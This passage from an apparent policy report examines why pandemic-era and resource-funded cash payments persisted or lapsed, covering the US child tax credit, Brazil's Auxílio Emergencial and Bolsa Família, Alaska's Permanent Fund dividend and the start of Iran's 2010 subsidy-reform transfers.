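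Confusion with other aid probably weakened support for the payments. They came from a pandemic relief law, four months after a stimulus cheque, and many parents assumed they were another temporary measure, which was true under the law as it stood. A family that sees $550 a month as a temporary bonus has less reason to budget around it or to resent losing it.

The idea that too few parents credited Biden with the payments is a less convincing explanation. The White House did not put his name on them, officials used several names for the programme, and the administration publicised it quietly to avoid antagonising Manchin. But parents got letters about the money and saw it arrive in their accounts, so the credit was far more visible than most tax breaks. The Fighting Chance surveys also found that recipients thought better of Biden and his party while the payments continued, so enough of them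 apparently made the connection to affect the results.

Michener puts more weight on who the recipients were. Voters sympathise with children and working parents but often regard poor adults without jobs as undeserving, and the expanded credit went to all of these groups. Those who needed it most had little political influence. Middle-class parents had more, but few of them mobilised. Fewer than a third of households received the credit, and the Economic Security Project acknowledged that early polls showed hostility among older and wealthier voters. A payment to every adult would avoid some of this resentment, although it would still go to people without jobs.

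Manchin's refusal to support the bill was the immediate cause of the expiration. With his vote, the larger credit would have continued through 2022. The prediction was still wrong, because it held that public pressure would make opposition too politically damaging for politicians like him. National approval did little to help when the decision rested with a senator from West Virginia, and no Republican senator felt enough pressure to vote for the bill in his place. The House bill would also have extended the higher amount for only a year, so supporters would have had to pass another extension just as Republicans were about to take control of the House.

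The pause on student loan payments, which Michener also studied, shows how much a policy's survival depends on the procedure for extending it. The pause began in March 2020, and Presidents Trump and Biden repeatedly extended it by executive action, without a new vote in Congress. Borrowers were also better organised than parents, and the pause continued until Congress forced it to end in the 2023 debt ceiling deal. Michener considers it too early to conclude that feedback from the child credit has failed for good, although the narrower prediction that a year of payments would secure an extension did fail.

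Campaigners tried again to restore the expanded credit in December 2022, by then relying more on what businesses wanted than on how parents might vote. Companies wanted Congress to restore tax breaks for research, and the credit's supporters refused to let those pass unless the credit came back too. Congress approved neither the tax breaks nor the expanded credit.

### The credit after the 2025 tax law

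The ordinary credit's $2,000 maximum was also temporary. Republicans had doubled it from $1,000 in their 2017 tax law and set the increase to expire at the end of 2025. This time Congress acted before the deadline. The tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 raised the maximum to $2,200 per child, made the higher credit permanent and indexed it to inflation from 2026. It did not restore the 2021 expansion's monthly payments or full refundability.

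Congress let the 2021 expansion of the credit expire, but in 2025 it renewed the 2017 expansion. A lapse in 2025 would have raised taxes on millions of middle-class families, and the party in power wanted to renew its whole 2017 tax law, including the popular credit. So supporters did not have to rely on parents to change a reluctant senator's mind.

The renewed credit of $2,200 bought less in 2025 than the doubled credit of $2,000 had when it began in 2018, because US prices rose by more than a quarter over that period. Indexation limits further losses, but families with low earnings still cannot claim the full amount. If her earnings are still $12,500, the mother with two children receives $1,500 a year, the same as before 2021.

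## Brazil's emergency aid and the pandemic programmes of other countries

Most governments that paid cash during the pandemic stopped within months. A World Bank team led by Gentilini tracked the programmes throughout 2020 and 2021. *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times* (Gentilini 2022) lists 1,023 cash measures in 203 countries, which reached 1.36 billion people, about one in six worldwide. The average payment equalled 46% of median income, which was generous by earlier standards, but the average programme lasted only 4.5 months. Where data exist, governments extended 16% of programmes, by an average of 6.3 months. By February 2022, only about a fifth of social protection measures with data, cash or otherwise, were still running.

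Many programmes made only a single payment. Nine months into the pandemic, researchers reported on a World Bank blog that 30% of cash programmes were one-off. That December, Oxfam (2020) separately estimated that 41% of government support was one-off. The World Bank figures give a small island's scheme the same weight as Brazil's, so they are a better guide to what governments chose than to what a typical recipient got.

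Across 80 low- and middle-income countries, Gentilini found no correlation between how many months severe restrictions lasted and how many months people received cash. Governments often decided late whether to continue their schemes. Jersey extended its scheme on the day it was due to end, and the Maldives let its scheme lapse and brought it back in October 2020. Some of the payments that reached the most people were also the most clearly temporary. Taiwan's stimulus vouchers reached 96% of the population, but people had to spend them by the end of 2020.

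Public sympathy may have been temporary too. In a German study that Gentilini cites, Ebbinghaus and colleagues found that support for unemployment insurance and family benefits rose early in the pandemic and returned to its old level within a year. Gronbach and Seekings, writing about African cities, concluded that the pandemic strengthened coalitions for reform only where they already existed. Brazil already had such a coalition, as well as a cash programme that had been running for 17 years.

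### The Auxílio Emergencial

That programme was Bolsa Família ("family grant"), which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created in 2003. It pays poor families a monthly sum if their children attend school and get their vaccinations. In 2019 it paid an average of about R$190 a month to about 13 million families and cost about R$30 billion.

When Covid-19 arrived, President Jair Bolsonaro's government offered informal workers R$200 a month, about $39, for three months. Members of Congress thought this was too little and backed a bill for R$500. Facing defeat, the government raised its offer to R$600, according to *Who Is Responsible for the Emergency Aid?* (Batista Pereira, Russo and Nunes, 2023). Congress passed the Auxílio Emergencial ("emergency aid") at that amount.

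Adults without a formal job qualified if their family's monthly income was no more than half the minimum wage per person (R$522.50 at the time) or three minimum wages in total. Up to two people in a household could claim, and single mothers got R$1,200. About 68 million people received the aid in 2020. It cost R$293 billion, around 4% of national output and nearly ten times Bolsa Família's annual budget.

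People joined the programme in three ways. The government automatically moved Bolsa Família families onto the emergency payment if it paid them more. It also checked the Cadastro Único, a national register of low-income households that municipalities compile, and paid eligible people it found there. Everyone else applied through a website or phone app run by Caixa, a state-owned bank, which opened digital accounts for them. More than half of recipients applied this way, and many were street vendors, cleaners and other informal workers who were not on any social programme's records. Cash withdrawals began on 27 April 2020, four weeks after Congress approved the bill.

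### How R$600 became the permanent floor

As it moved from emergency aid to permanent benefit, the payment fell by half, stopped for three months, came back smaller and then rose again as an election approached.

| Period | Programme | Monthly payment | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bolsa Família | About R$190 per family on average | About 13 million families |
| April–August 2020 | Auxílio Emergencial | R$600 per adult, R$1,200 for single mothers | About 68 million people |
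| September–December 2020 | Auxílio Emergencial | R$300, or R$600 for single mothers | Fewer, under tighter rules |
| January–March 2021 | Bolsa Família only | Pre-pandemic amounts | About 14 million families |
| April–October 2021 | Auxílio Emergencial | R$150 to R$375 per family | About 39 million recipients |
| November 2021 | Auxílio Brasil | About R$220 per family on average | About 14.5 million families |
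| December 2021–July 2022 | Auxílio Brasil | At least R$400 per family | About 18 million families |
| August–December 2022 | Auxílio Brasil | At least R$600 per family | Over 20 million families |
| From March 2023 | Bolsa Família | At least R$600 per family, plus supplements for children | About 21 million families at first |
| November 2026 | Bolsa Família | At least R$691 per family | 19.1 million families |

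In November 2021 Bolsonaro replaced Bolsa Família with Auxílio Brasil, which Brasil de Fato (2022) described as an outgrowth of the emergency aid. The new programme served much the same families, and its first payments were only slightly larger. The following month they rose to R$400.

The rise to R$600 was part of a R$41.2 billion package that Congress approved in July 2022, three months before a presidential election. In a Datafolha poll reported by The Brazilian Report (2022), 61% of Brazilians saw Bolsonaro's welfare increases solely as a way to win votes. The extra R$200 was due to expire on 31 December, but Bolsonaro and his main rival, Lula, both promised during the campaign to keep the R$600. Lula also promised another R$150 for each young child. Lula won, and in March 2023 his government restored the Bolsa Família name and the full school and vaccination conditions, and kept R$600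 as the minimum.

The programme is far larger than it was before the pandemic. O Dia's *Beneficiários com NIS de final 3 a 0 recebem Bolsa Família* (2026) puts the average payment in November 2026 at R$783.63, about four times the 2019 average. Brazilian prices rose by a little over 40% in between, so the average family on the programme gets nearly three times as much in real terms. PortalR3's *Caixa começa a pagar parcela do Bolsa Família de novembro* (2026) gives that month's total as R$15 billion. At that rate the programme costs R$180 billion a year, six times the 2019 figure, or about four times after inflation.

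An emergency payment can raise the permanent level of a benefit, even if the emergency programme ends. The R$600 figure began as a last-minute offer in a dispute with Congress in March 2020, and two years later both candidates felt they had to match it. By then inflation had reduced its value, and it was paid per family rather than per adult. The present minimum of R$691 buys only about what R$490 bought in April 2020.

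### Why the higher amount survived

Brazil already had a programme and a register, so officials could raise the amount for families they were already paying without having to build a permanent scheme out of the emergency one. Gentilini found that existing programmes and those using social registries were generally faster to expand. That helps explain how Brazil could raise the benefit, but not why politicians kept it at the higher level. The US also expanded an existing benefit, the child tax credit, but the expansion lapsed.

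The timing of the elections probably explains the different outcomes. The US expansion expired almost a year before the next congressional elections. Brazil's extra R$200 was due to expire two months after a presidential vote, so each candidate had to tell more than 20 million families whether their payment would fall by a third in January. Once one had promised R$600, the other could not offer less without risking votes. An expiry date usually helps politicians avoid blame for a cut, but with this one the candidates had to take a position while recipients could still vote against them.

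Funding the promises was difficult because a 2016 constitutional amendment had limited the growth of most federal spending to inflation. Congress changed the constitution on three occasions, each requiring three-fifths of both houses. In December 2021 it postponed some court-ordered government debts and recalculated the cap, which freed more than R$100 billion for 2022. One of the amendments passed that month also gave socially vulnerable Brazilians a constitutional right to a basic family income through a permanent programme, but set no amount. In July 2022 Congress declared a state of emergency, which allowed it to avoid a ban on expanding benefits in an election year. Only one senator voted against the measure. Lula's party attacked it as electioneering but voted for it, since opposing it would have meant voting against money for the poor. After the election, in December 2022, Congress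 raised the cap by R$145 billion for 2023, including about R$70 billion for the larger family benefit.

These votes required more than a bare majority, so they show how broad the agreement was. To fund the higher benefit, Congress borrowed, delayed other payments and loosened its own rules. A dividend with a dedicated source of income, such as a fund holding AI shares, would depend less on such measures, but legislators could still spend the fund's income on something else.

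A government seeking re-election might have raised the benefit even without the R$600 pandemic payment, because inflation was above 10% in the year to mid-2022, food prices were rising and Bolsa Família had been losing value for years. This can't be tested, but the choice of the same round figure suggests that the earlier payment influenced what voters and politicians considered normal.

### The effect on approval and votes

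Bolsonaro gained popularity from a payment that he had tried to keep small. His approval rose from 32% before the payments to 37% in August 2020 and was still 37% in December, the highest level of his term to that point. Disapproval among poorer Brazilians fell from 45% to 27% by December.

Batista Pereira and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people online in June 2020. When asked who was responsible for Brazil's emergency aid, 47.5% named Congress and 38% named the president. Recipients approved of Bolsonaro more than comparable non-recipients did, but only among people who credited him with the aid. The survey cannot show that the money caused the approval, because people who already liked Bolsonaro may have been more likely to credit him.

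In an experiment within the same survey, a random group read a short account of how the government had offered R$200 and Congress had pressed for more, then rated Congress and the president again. Their opinion of Congress improved by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, while their opinion of the president did not change. The groups differed somewhat by chance, so the result depends on statistical adjustment. It still suggests that a president can keep the credit for a popular payment even after voters learn that the legislature pushed for a larger one.

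Bolsonaro's gain in popularity did not last after the payments stopped. By late January 2021 Datafolha put his approval at 31%, although a deadly second wave of Covid-19 was under way and could explain much of the fall. American parents' support for Democrats similarly faded after the child payments ended.

The evidence on the 2022 increase is mixed, but most of it points to a small electoral effect. A Quaest poll released in early August found that Bolsonaro's approval among the poor had recovered after the increase was announced, according to MercoPress' *Brazil* (2022). The larger payments had not yet begun, so the poll could measure only the reaction to the announcement. Two weeks later, Quaest found that Lula's lead among Auxílio Brasil recipients had grown, according to The Brazilian Report (2022).

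Interviews suggest why the payments won Bolsonaro so little loyalty. *Jair Bolsonaro struggles to sway Brazil's poor voters with welfare boost* (Savarese, 2022) describes families in one of the country's poorest regions who could afford meat again and were grateful, even though the increase was an obvious election-year move. In focus groups for *A percepção do Auxílio Brasil entre os beneficiários* (Patriota, 2023), recipients did not see Bolsonaro as committed to the poorest. Lula, who had founded Bolsa Família, was also promising the same R$600, so recipients had no financial reason to prefer Bolsonaro. This competition protected the payment but made it nearly useless for winning votes. Bolsonaro lost the runoff by 49.1% to 50.9%.

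### Lost coverage and the 2026 increase

The permanent programme never covered as many people as the emergency aid. In mid-2020 about 44% of Brazilian households included someone who received the Auxílio Emergencial, while Bolsa Família now reaches roughly a quarter. When the emergency payments ended in October 2021, more than 20 million recipients got nothing from the programme that followed.

The people who lost out were mostly informal workers just above the poverty line. For example, a street vendor and a cleaner with one child and an income of R$400 per head could together claim R$1,200 a month in April 2020, but by the end of 2021 their income was above the limit for any payment. The income limit for joining Bolsa Família is still only R$218 per head. Brazil is therefore good evidence that a crisis can raise the value of a benefit for the poor, but much weaker evidence that near-universal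 coverage can continue after the crisis ends.

Coverage has also fallen since 2023, from about 21 million families to 19.1 million. Some families' incomes rose above the limit, and officials removed claims that broke the rules, many of them from people registered as living alone. A minimum payment per family, regardless of size, had given couples a reason to register separately, and the number of one-person families had more than doubled between late 2021 and the end of 2022.

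Those who remained received a benefit that shrank in real terms. The government kept the R$600 floor unchanged from March 2023 until October 2026, by which time inflation had reduced its value by about 13%. Máximo (2026), in *Bolsa Família não terá reajuste previsto no Orçamento de 2027*, reported that the programme's allocation also fell, from R$167.2 billion in 2025 to R$158.6 billion in 2026, and that the draft budget for 2027, sent to Congress on 31 August, set aside R$157.1 billion and left the floor at R$600.

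Seventeen days later, and 17 days before the first round of the presidential election, Lula raised Bolsa Família payments by 15%. The decree presented the increase as compensation for inflation since March 2023, according to *Brazil's Lula announces 15% increase in flagship welfare payments* (Hughes, 2026). *Governo Lula aumenta "Bolsa Família" em 15% a 17 dias das eleições* (Observador, 2026) reported that Lula's opponent, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, called it desperation. Economists quoted in *Reajuste do Bolsa Família 2026* (Amantéa, 2026) asked why the government had waited, since accumulated inflation would have justified a rise in January.

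Lula trailed in the first round by about 45% to 47%. The larger payments began on 19 October, and six days later he won the runoff with 51.79% of the vote, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). This timing does not show that the payments decided the result, because voters had known about the increase since before the first round, and Jair Bolsonaro had lost four years earlier despite a much larger increase.

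The new floor has no expiry date, unlike the 2022 increase, but the 2027 draft budget left out its R$22.7 billion cost. Amantéa reported that the government might have to freeze up to R$57.7 billion of spending next year to meet its fiscal targets. When Lula announced the increase, his government had not said which spending it would cut to pay for it, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Reajuste do Bolsa Família vai custar R$ 22,7 bi em 2027* (2026). Recipients still have no automatic protection against inflation, and the next presidential election is not until 2030.

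## Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend

Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal cash dividend each year since 1982, and several of the 2026 proposals for public funds holding AI shares cite it as a model. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund built from oil revenue, so the state has not had to borrow for the payments as Brazil did. State law sets a formula for the amount, which legislators followed from 1983 to 2015. They have paid less than it requires every year since, even though the fund has kept growing.

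### How the fund began

In the late 1960s oil companies found a vast field at Prudhoe Bay on Alaska's northern coast. The state sold drilling rights there in 1969 for about $900 million, more than seven times its budget that year. It spent the money on infrastructure and social programmes, and nothing was left by the time oil entered the trans-Alaska pipeline in 1977. By 1975 people across the state were asking where the $900 million had gone. According to Persily (2026), in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years*, that question helped build support for saving the next windfall.

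Governor Jay Hammond proposed a fund whose capital politicians could not spend. Voters approved it as an amendment to the state constitution in November 1976, by 75,588 votes to 38,518. The amendment requires the state to deposit at least 25% of its mineral royalties and related income in the fund. The fund must keep and invest this money, called the principal, but the legislature may spend the investment earnings.

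The first deposit into the fund, made on 28 February 1977, was $734,000, the figure given on the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's history page, *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. The fund's trustees put it at $734 million in the corporation's anniversary article, *Half a Century of the Alaska Permanent Fund*, but that is too high. The pipeline was still unfinished that February, and even in fiscal year 1981, with oil flowing and prices high, petroleum revenue paid directly into the fund was only $400 million.

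Hammond also wanted the fund to pay a dividend. He expected later politicians to look for ways to spend the savings, and thought residents who received a cheque every year would have a personal reason to stop them. He was deliberately trying to create policy feedback. The 1980 law that set up the dividend listed residents' "increased awareness and involvement" in the fund among its aims. It also described Alaska's natural resources as belonging to Alaskans, which made the payment a citizen dividend rather than welfare.

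### From unequal shares to an equal payment

The first version of the dividend favoured long-term residents. Each adult would get $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, so a newcomer would get $50 and someone who had lived there the whole time would get $1,050. A couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978 sued.

The state defended the plan partly by arguing that equal shares would encourage risky investment. Residents would expect population growth to dilute their future dividends, so they would press the legislature to chase high returns while their shares were still large. The state argued that shares that grew with each year of residence would encourage patience. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the state, eight to one, in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). It held that an incentive for the future could not justify rewarding people for the 21 years before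 the law existed, and that a state may not distribute benefits to reward past contributions. The Court warned that states could otherwise vary university fees or even taxes by length of residence.

Alaska switched to an equal payment for adults and children and sent the first cheques, for $1,000 each, later in 1982. Legislators chose that amount because it was a round number. It covered three years, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Dividend Amount by Year*, so the drop to $386 in 1983 was not really a cut.

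Residents now qualify after living in the state for a full calendar year, with exceptions such as people in prison for a felony. According to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, the 2024 dividend went to 624,489 people, or 84% of the population. That share was down from 87% in 2015, a much smaller decline than in the amount of the dividend.

### The dividend formula

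The formula has three steps, which the justices set out in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The corporation that manages the fund adds up its net income over the last five fiscal years and takes 21% of the total. Half of that amount goes to dividends. The state then divides it by the number of eligible residents:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × five-year net income ÷ number of recipients

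Net income here includes interest, rent, company dividends and profits on assets the fund has sold, but not paper gains on assets it still holds. Since 21% of a five-year total is slightly more than one average year's income, residents receive a little over half of an average year's net income under the formula.

The formula takes 21% of the fund's income over five years and allots half of that to dividends. In 2016 this produced an estimated $1.362 billion, which implies a five-year income of about $12.97 billion. Divided among the 638,178 people paid that year, the dividend money comes to about $2,130 each, before administrative and other costs.

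Averaging over five years makes the effect of a bad year smaller but longer-lasting. Losses from the 2008–09 financial crisis held the dividend down to $878 in 2012 and $900 in 2013. When the worst year dropped out of the calculation in 2014, the dividend more than doubled to $1,884.

### Why the principal was protected and the dividend was not

The 1976 amendment protects only the fund's principal, which the legislature cannot spend unless voters amend the constitution again. The fund's realised earnings go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which a simple majority of legislators can spend on anything.

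An older part of the constitution weakened the dividend further. Its drafters banned setting revenue aside for a fixed purpose, which they regarded as "a fiscal evil", because they wanted the legislature and governor to weigh every use of public money against the others each year. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund, but not money coming out. By 1983, state lawyers had warned that paying dividends without an appropriation might be unconstitutional. The legislature had approved the transfer every year from the start, and the dividend depended on that vote, but few residents had reason to notice while legislators kept following the formula.

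Public opinion protected the dividend for a long time. In September 1999, after a collapse in oil prices caused a budget deficit, the state held an advisory vote on spending some of the fund's earnings on public services after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% voted no, which discouraged politicians from spending the earnings this way for more than fifteen years.

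Oil prices collapsed again from 2014, and the state began to use up its other savings. In May 2016 the legislature approved the full $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker, an independent, vetoed part of it, leaving $695.65 million. The legislature needed a three-quarters vote to override him, and it met in July without doing so. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that this was "by far" his hardest decision as governor, but that there would be no future dividends without it.

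Walker presented the cut as a rescue in a budget crisis, one of the conditions on Pierson's list. The veto also spared legislators most of the blame, because they had voted for the full dividend in May and did not have to act in July for the cut to stand.

Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued to restore the money. The amendment puts the fund's income into the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend law was such a provision, so the money should move automatically and the governor could not veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017, reading the phrase as letting the legislature choose where to keep the income but not bypass the yearly budget. The justices found no sign that voters in 1976 had understood it differently. Hammond had written, days before that vote, that the legislature would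 be able to appropriate the income.

The Alaska Supreme Court concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reports the losing side's complaint that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that requires them to pay. They have ignored it ever since, although the dividend formula is still in the statute.

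### The 5% draw and the yearly bargaining

In 2018 the legislature agreed to use the fund's earnings for public services as well as dividends, and adopted a rule limiting the total. Each year the state may withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. The limit was 5.25% for the rule's first three years.

The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Celebrating 50 Years* (2026) shows how the state's withdrawal for fiscal 2027 is calculated. The fund ended fiscal years 2021 to 2025 at $81.5 billion, $75.9 billion, $77.6 billion, $80.0 billion and $84.7 billion. The average is $79.9 billion, 5% of which is $4.0 billion. The corporation aims to earn 5% a year above inflation over the long run. If it succeeds, the state can withdraw this much without reducing the fund's real value.

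The rule limits how much the state withdraws but does not divide the money between dividends and services. The old formula still promises residents about half of the fund's realised income, whatever else the state needs to pay for. In 2026 a full dividend would have taken roughly $2.3 billion of the $4.0 billion. The legislature settles the conflict each year in the budget, and the dividend has usually lost:

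| Year | Payment per person | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment, covering three years |
| 1984 | $331 | Lowest payment |
| 2000 | $1,964 | Followed a long rise in share prices |
| 2013 | $900 | Average still included financial crisis losses |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last year under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Halved by veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | |
| 2018 | $1,600 | |
| 2019 | $1,606 | |
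| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2021 | $1,114 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Includes $662 for energy costs |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 for energy costs |

Voters reacted to the cut. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won after promising full dividends. Dunleavy then proposed about $3,000 for 2020, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *Alaskans flock to register for PFD*, but residents received $992. Alaska's governor can reduce an appropriation but not increase one, so Walker could halve the dividend with a veto, while Dunleavy needed a majority in the legislature to restore it and never got one. The dividend was large in 2022, an election year when high oil prices had filled the state's accounts, but it fell by more than half the next year.

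War in the Persian Gulf had pushed up oil prices, and the fund earned a record $8.2 billion in realised income in the fiscal year to June 2026. It ended that year at $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Yet the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) announced a payment of $1,200, made up of a $1,000 dividend and $200 towards energy costs. In *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026), Brad Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, estimated that the formula would have given each resident roughly $3,900. His estimate may be too low if it does not fully reflect the record income.

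The dividend averaged $1,540 from 1996 to 2000 and $1,700 from 2022 to 2026, but prices had almost doubled in between, so the later payments bought around 40% less. A 2026 dividend of $3,900 would have been worth about as much as the 2000 dividend. The loss came from the legislature's decisions about how to divide the money, not from weak investments. From autumn 2018 to autumn 2025, dividends came to about 30% of what the state withdrew from the fund. The 2026 dividend takes about 18% of that year's withdrawal.

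The legislature has also neglected the fund itself, though less visibly. The constitution bars politicians from spending the principal but does not require them to maintain its value. The law provides for a yearly transfer from the earnings reserve to protect the principal against inflation, but the legislature must appropriate this money too. It appropriated none of the roughly $1.6 billion due for fiscal 2026. The trustees put the accumulated shortfall in early 2026 at $4.6 billion. Legislators put it at $573 million because they counted an earlier special deposit as inflation protection.

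The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation would like voters to merge the fund's principal and earnings reserve into one account with a constitutional limit on withdrawals. According to its *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, this would protect the whole fund against inflation and overspending. The merger would not guarantee residents any particular share of the withdrawals.

### The dispute over who should pay

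Critics of the smaller dividend regard it as a tax. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, has called it "the most regressive tax ever proposed", because everyone loses the same number of dollars whatever their income. In 2026 a family of four received about $10,800 less than the formula would have paid. That is 27% of income for a family earning $40,000 and under 3% for one earning $400,000. A flat income tax of 5% would cost the poorer family $2,000 and the richer one $20,000. Ignoring federal taxes, the poorer family would be much better off with the income tax and a full dividend, and the richer family with the smaller dividend and no income tax.

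Keithley adds that cutting dividends takes more from Alaskans as a group than other ways of raising money. He relies on *Economic Impacts of Alaska Fiscal Options* (Watson, Burke and colleagues, 2026), in which the university's Institute of Social and Economic Research compared ways to close the state's deficit. For every $1 billion raised through smaller dividends, Alaskan households lose about $860 million, because they would have paid the rest in federal income tax on the dividends. Alaskans would bear about 84% of a progressive income tax, 80% of a flat one and 73% of a narrow sales tax, since visitors and seasonal workers would pay part of these. A dividend cut takes only two percentage points more from Alaskans than a progressive income tax, so the case for such a tax depends much more on which Alaskans pay than on how much they pay in total.

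Some people support the dividend because they want a smaller government. One argument for restoring the vetoed half of the dividend, filed with the Alaska Legislature, was that it would guard against excessive public spending and leave the money with the people best able to manage it. The dividend therefore has supporters on both the left and the right, though the left would fund it by introducing taxes and the right by cutting services.

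Defenders of the smaller dividend point to the state budget. Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, and the fund now supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, the money legislators can spend as they choose. Keithley puts the gap between the formula and actual payments in 2026 at about $1.8 billion. To pay that, the state could have introduced large taxes, but few states would tax their residents to send the same people cheques. Otherwise, it would have had to cut services deeply or withdraw more than 5% of the fund, which would leave less for future dividends.

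Schools are the clearest competing use for the money. Smith (2026), in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, reported that schools were due to receive $115 million of an oil revenue surplus of nearly $600 million in 2026. Divided among the nearly 600,000 people expected to receive a dividend, the schools' money would have added about $190 to each payment.

Alaska could also raise taxes instead of cutting dividends or services. Watson and colleagues, whose study the governor's office funded, found that higher taxes on oil and other companies would do the least damage to jobs and incomes of the 11 options they examined. They also estimated that uncertainty about the state's finances had lowered its economic growth by 2–3% over the past decade, according to the Juneau Independent. If so, the yearly bargaining hurts the economy regardless of who wins.

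### Effects on poverty and work

The dividend has reduced poverty considerably for a programme that pays rich and poor the same. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, used census records from 1990 onwards to compare the number of Alaskans below the poverty line with and without their dividends. Official surveys often miss payments to children, and he corrected for this. The dividend reduced the number of people in poverty by 20% to 40%, depending on the year. It lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22% among Indigenous people in rural areas, and from about 15% to 10% among all Alaskan children.

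These figures assume that people would have earned the same without the dividend. The effect also depends on the amount, and Berman found that it had weakened since 2000 as the payment lost value. Saport (2017), in *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*, reports an earlier estimate by Berman and Random Reamey that the large 2015 dividend lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty. Overall inequality hardly changed, because the dividend is small compared with the incomes of the well-off.

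The best-known study of the dividend's effect on employment is Jones and Marinescu's *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Almost everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, so they could not compare recipients with non-recipients inside the state. They instead compared Alaska in the decades after 1982 with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble the real one before that year. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for every other state as though it had introduced a dividend.

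Researchers found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs. Their best estimate was a rise of 0.1 percentage points. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of roughly one in ten. They could not tell from the data whether some full-time workers had cut their hours or people who had not been working had taken part-time jobs.

Earlier research on lottery winners implied that the extra income alone should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think recipients' spending offset this by creating jobs in local businesses. In support, they found signs of reduced work in industries that sell outside the state, but almost none in shops, restaurants and other businesses that depend on local customers. They describe this evidence as suggestive.

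The finding is limited because it comes from one unusual state, and the researchers had only a few years of data from before the dividend with which to match it. Alaska also abolished its income tax two years before the first payment, which may have encouraged people to work and hidden some of the dividend's effect. Feinberg and Kuehn used differences in dividends between years and family sizes and found that larger dividends reduced hours worked. Their method compares Alaskans with one another, so it leaves out any jobs that the spending creates across the whole state. Both results could therefore be right. Neither is strong evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on, since the average family's dividends totaled only about $3,900 a year.

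### Whether residents guarded the fund

In a spring 2017 survey of Alaskans that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of respondents said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, and 20% said it had made none. When asked how it affected work, 55% saw no effect, 21% a positive one and 16% a negative one.

Hammond intended this attachment to protect the fund. The 1999 vote is better evidence for his idea than the fact that politicians have never spent the principal. The constitution didn't protect the fund's earnings, yet residents kept them out of the general budget for almost two decades. The principal did have constitutional protection, and Norway's oil fund has kept its capital without paying citizens a dividend.

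Alaskans' support for the dividend did not protect it once the state ran short of money. The payment is visible, regular and nearly universal, which should help it survive according to Campbell's conditions. But the people who lose from a smaller dividend also use the schools and roads that the money pays for, and those with high incomes gain from avoiding an income tax, so they are not a separate group with a single interest like the pensioners in Pierson's theory. Legislators also set the amount from zero in each year's budget, so one who votes for $1,000 can say that residents are getting a dividend rather than losing $2,900.

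## Iran's monthly cash payments since 2010

In December 2010 Iran's government raised the prices of fuel, bread, electricity and water and began paying almost every resident 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. The amount stayed the same while prices rose, so the payment lost value without any decision to cut it, unlike Alaska's dividend, which legislators chose to reduce each year. By February 2023 the monthly payment was worth about $1.

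### Cheap fuel exchanged for cash

Iran produces its own oil and gas, and for decades the state sold energy at home far below the export price. The 2010 price increases removed subsidies worth $50–60 billion a year, according to *Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper (Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin, 2011). Richer people had gained most from the subsidies because they used more energy. In *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment*, Salehi-Isfahani (2014) calculated that a person in the richest tenth received 2.5 times as much from the subsidies as one in the poorest tenth, and about 15 times as much from cheap petrol. But energy and bread took up over 6% of the poorest tenth's budget and only 2% of the richest tenth's, so higher prices without compensation would have hurt the poor most.

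President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad wanted the reform mainly to redistribute income. The price of bread doubled, and rationed petrol went from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre. The monthly payment per person included 415,000 rials to compensate for energy and 40,000 for bread. A family of four with one car, buying only its monthly ration of 60 litres, paid 180,000 rials more a month for petrol and received 1.82 million rials in cash.

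That family's payment equalled about 60% of the minimum wage. Each person's payment equalled 28% of median spending. IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* reports that, after subtracting higher energy bills, the payments equalled 44% of income for the poorest fifth of households and 3% for the richest fifth. Relative to income, the payments were much larger than Alaska's.

### Deposits before the price rise

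Fuel rationing in 2007 had led to riots at petrol stations, so the government had reason to expect trouble, and this time it paid people before raising prices. Banks opened an estimated 16 million new accounts. From 19 October 2010, the government deposited two months' payments in them, about 800,000 rials per person, one group of provinces after another. Nobody could withdraw the money until the day prices rose, so tens of millions of people could see money that they would get only if the price increases went ahead.

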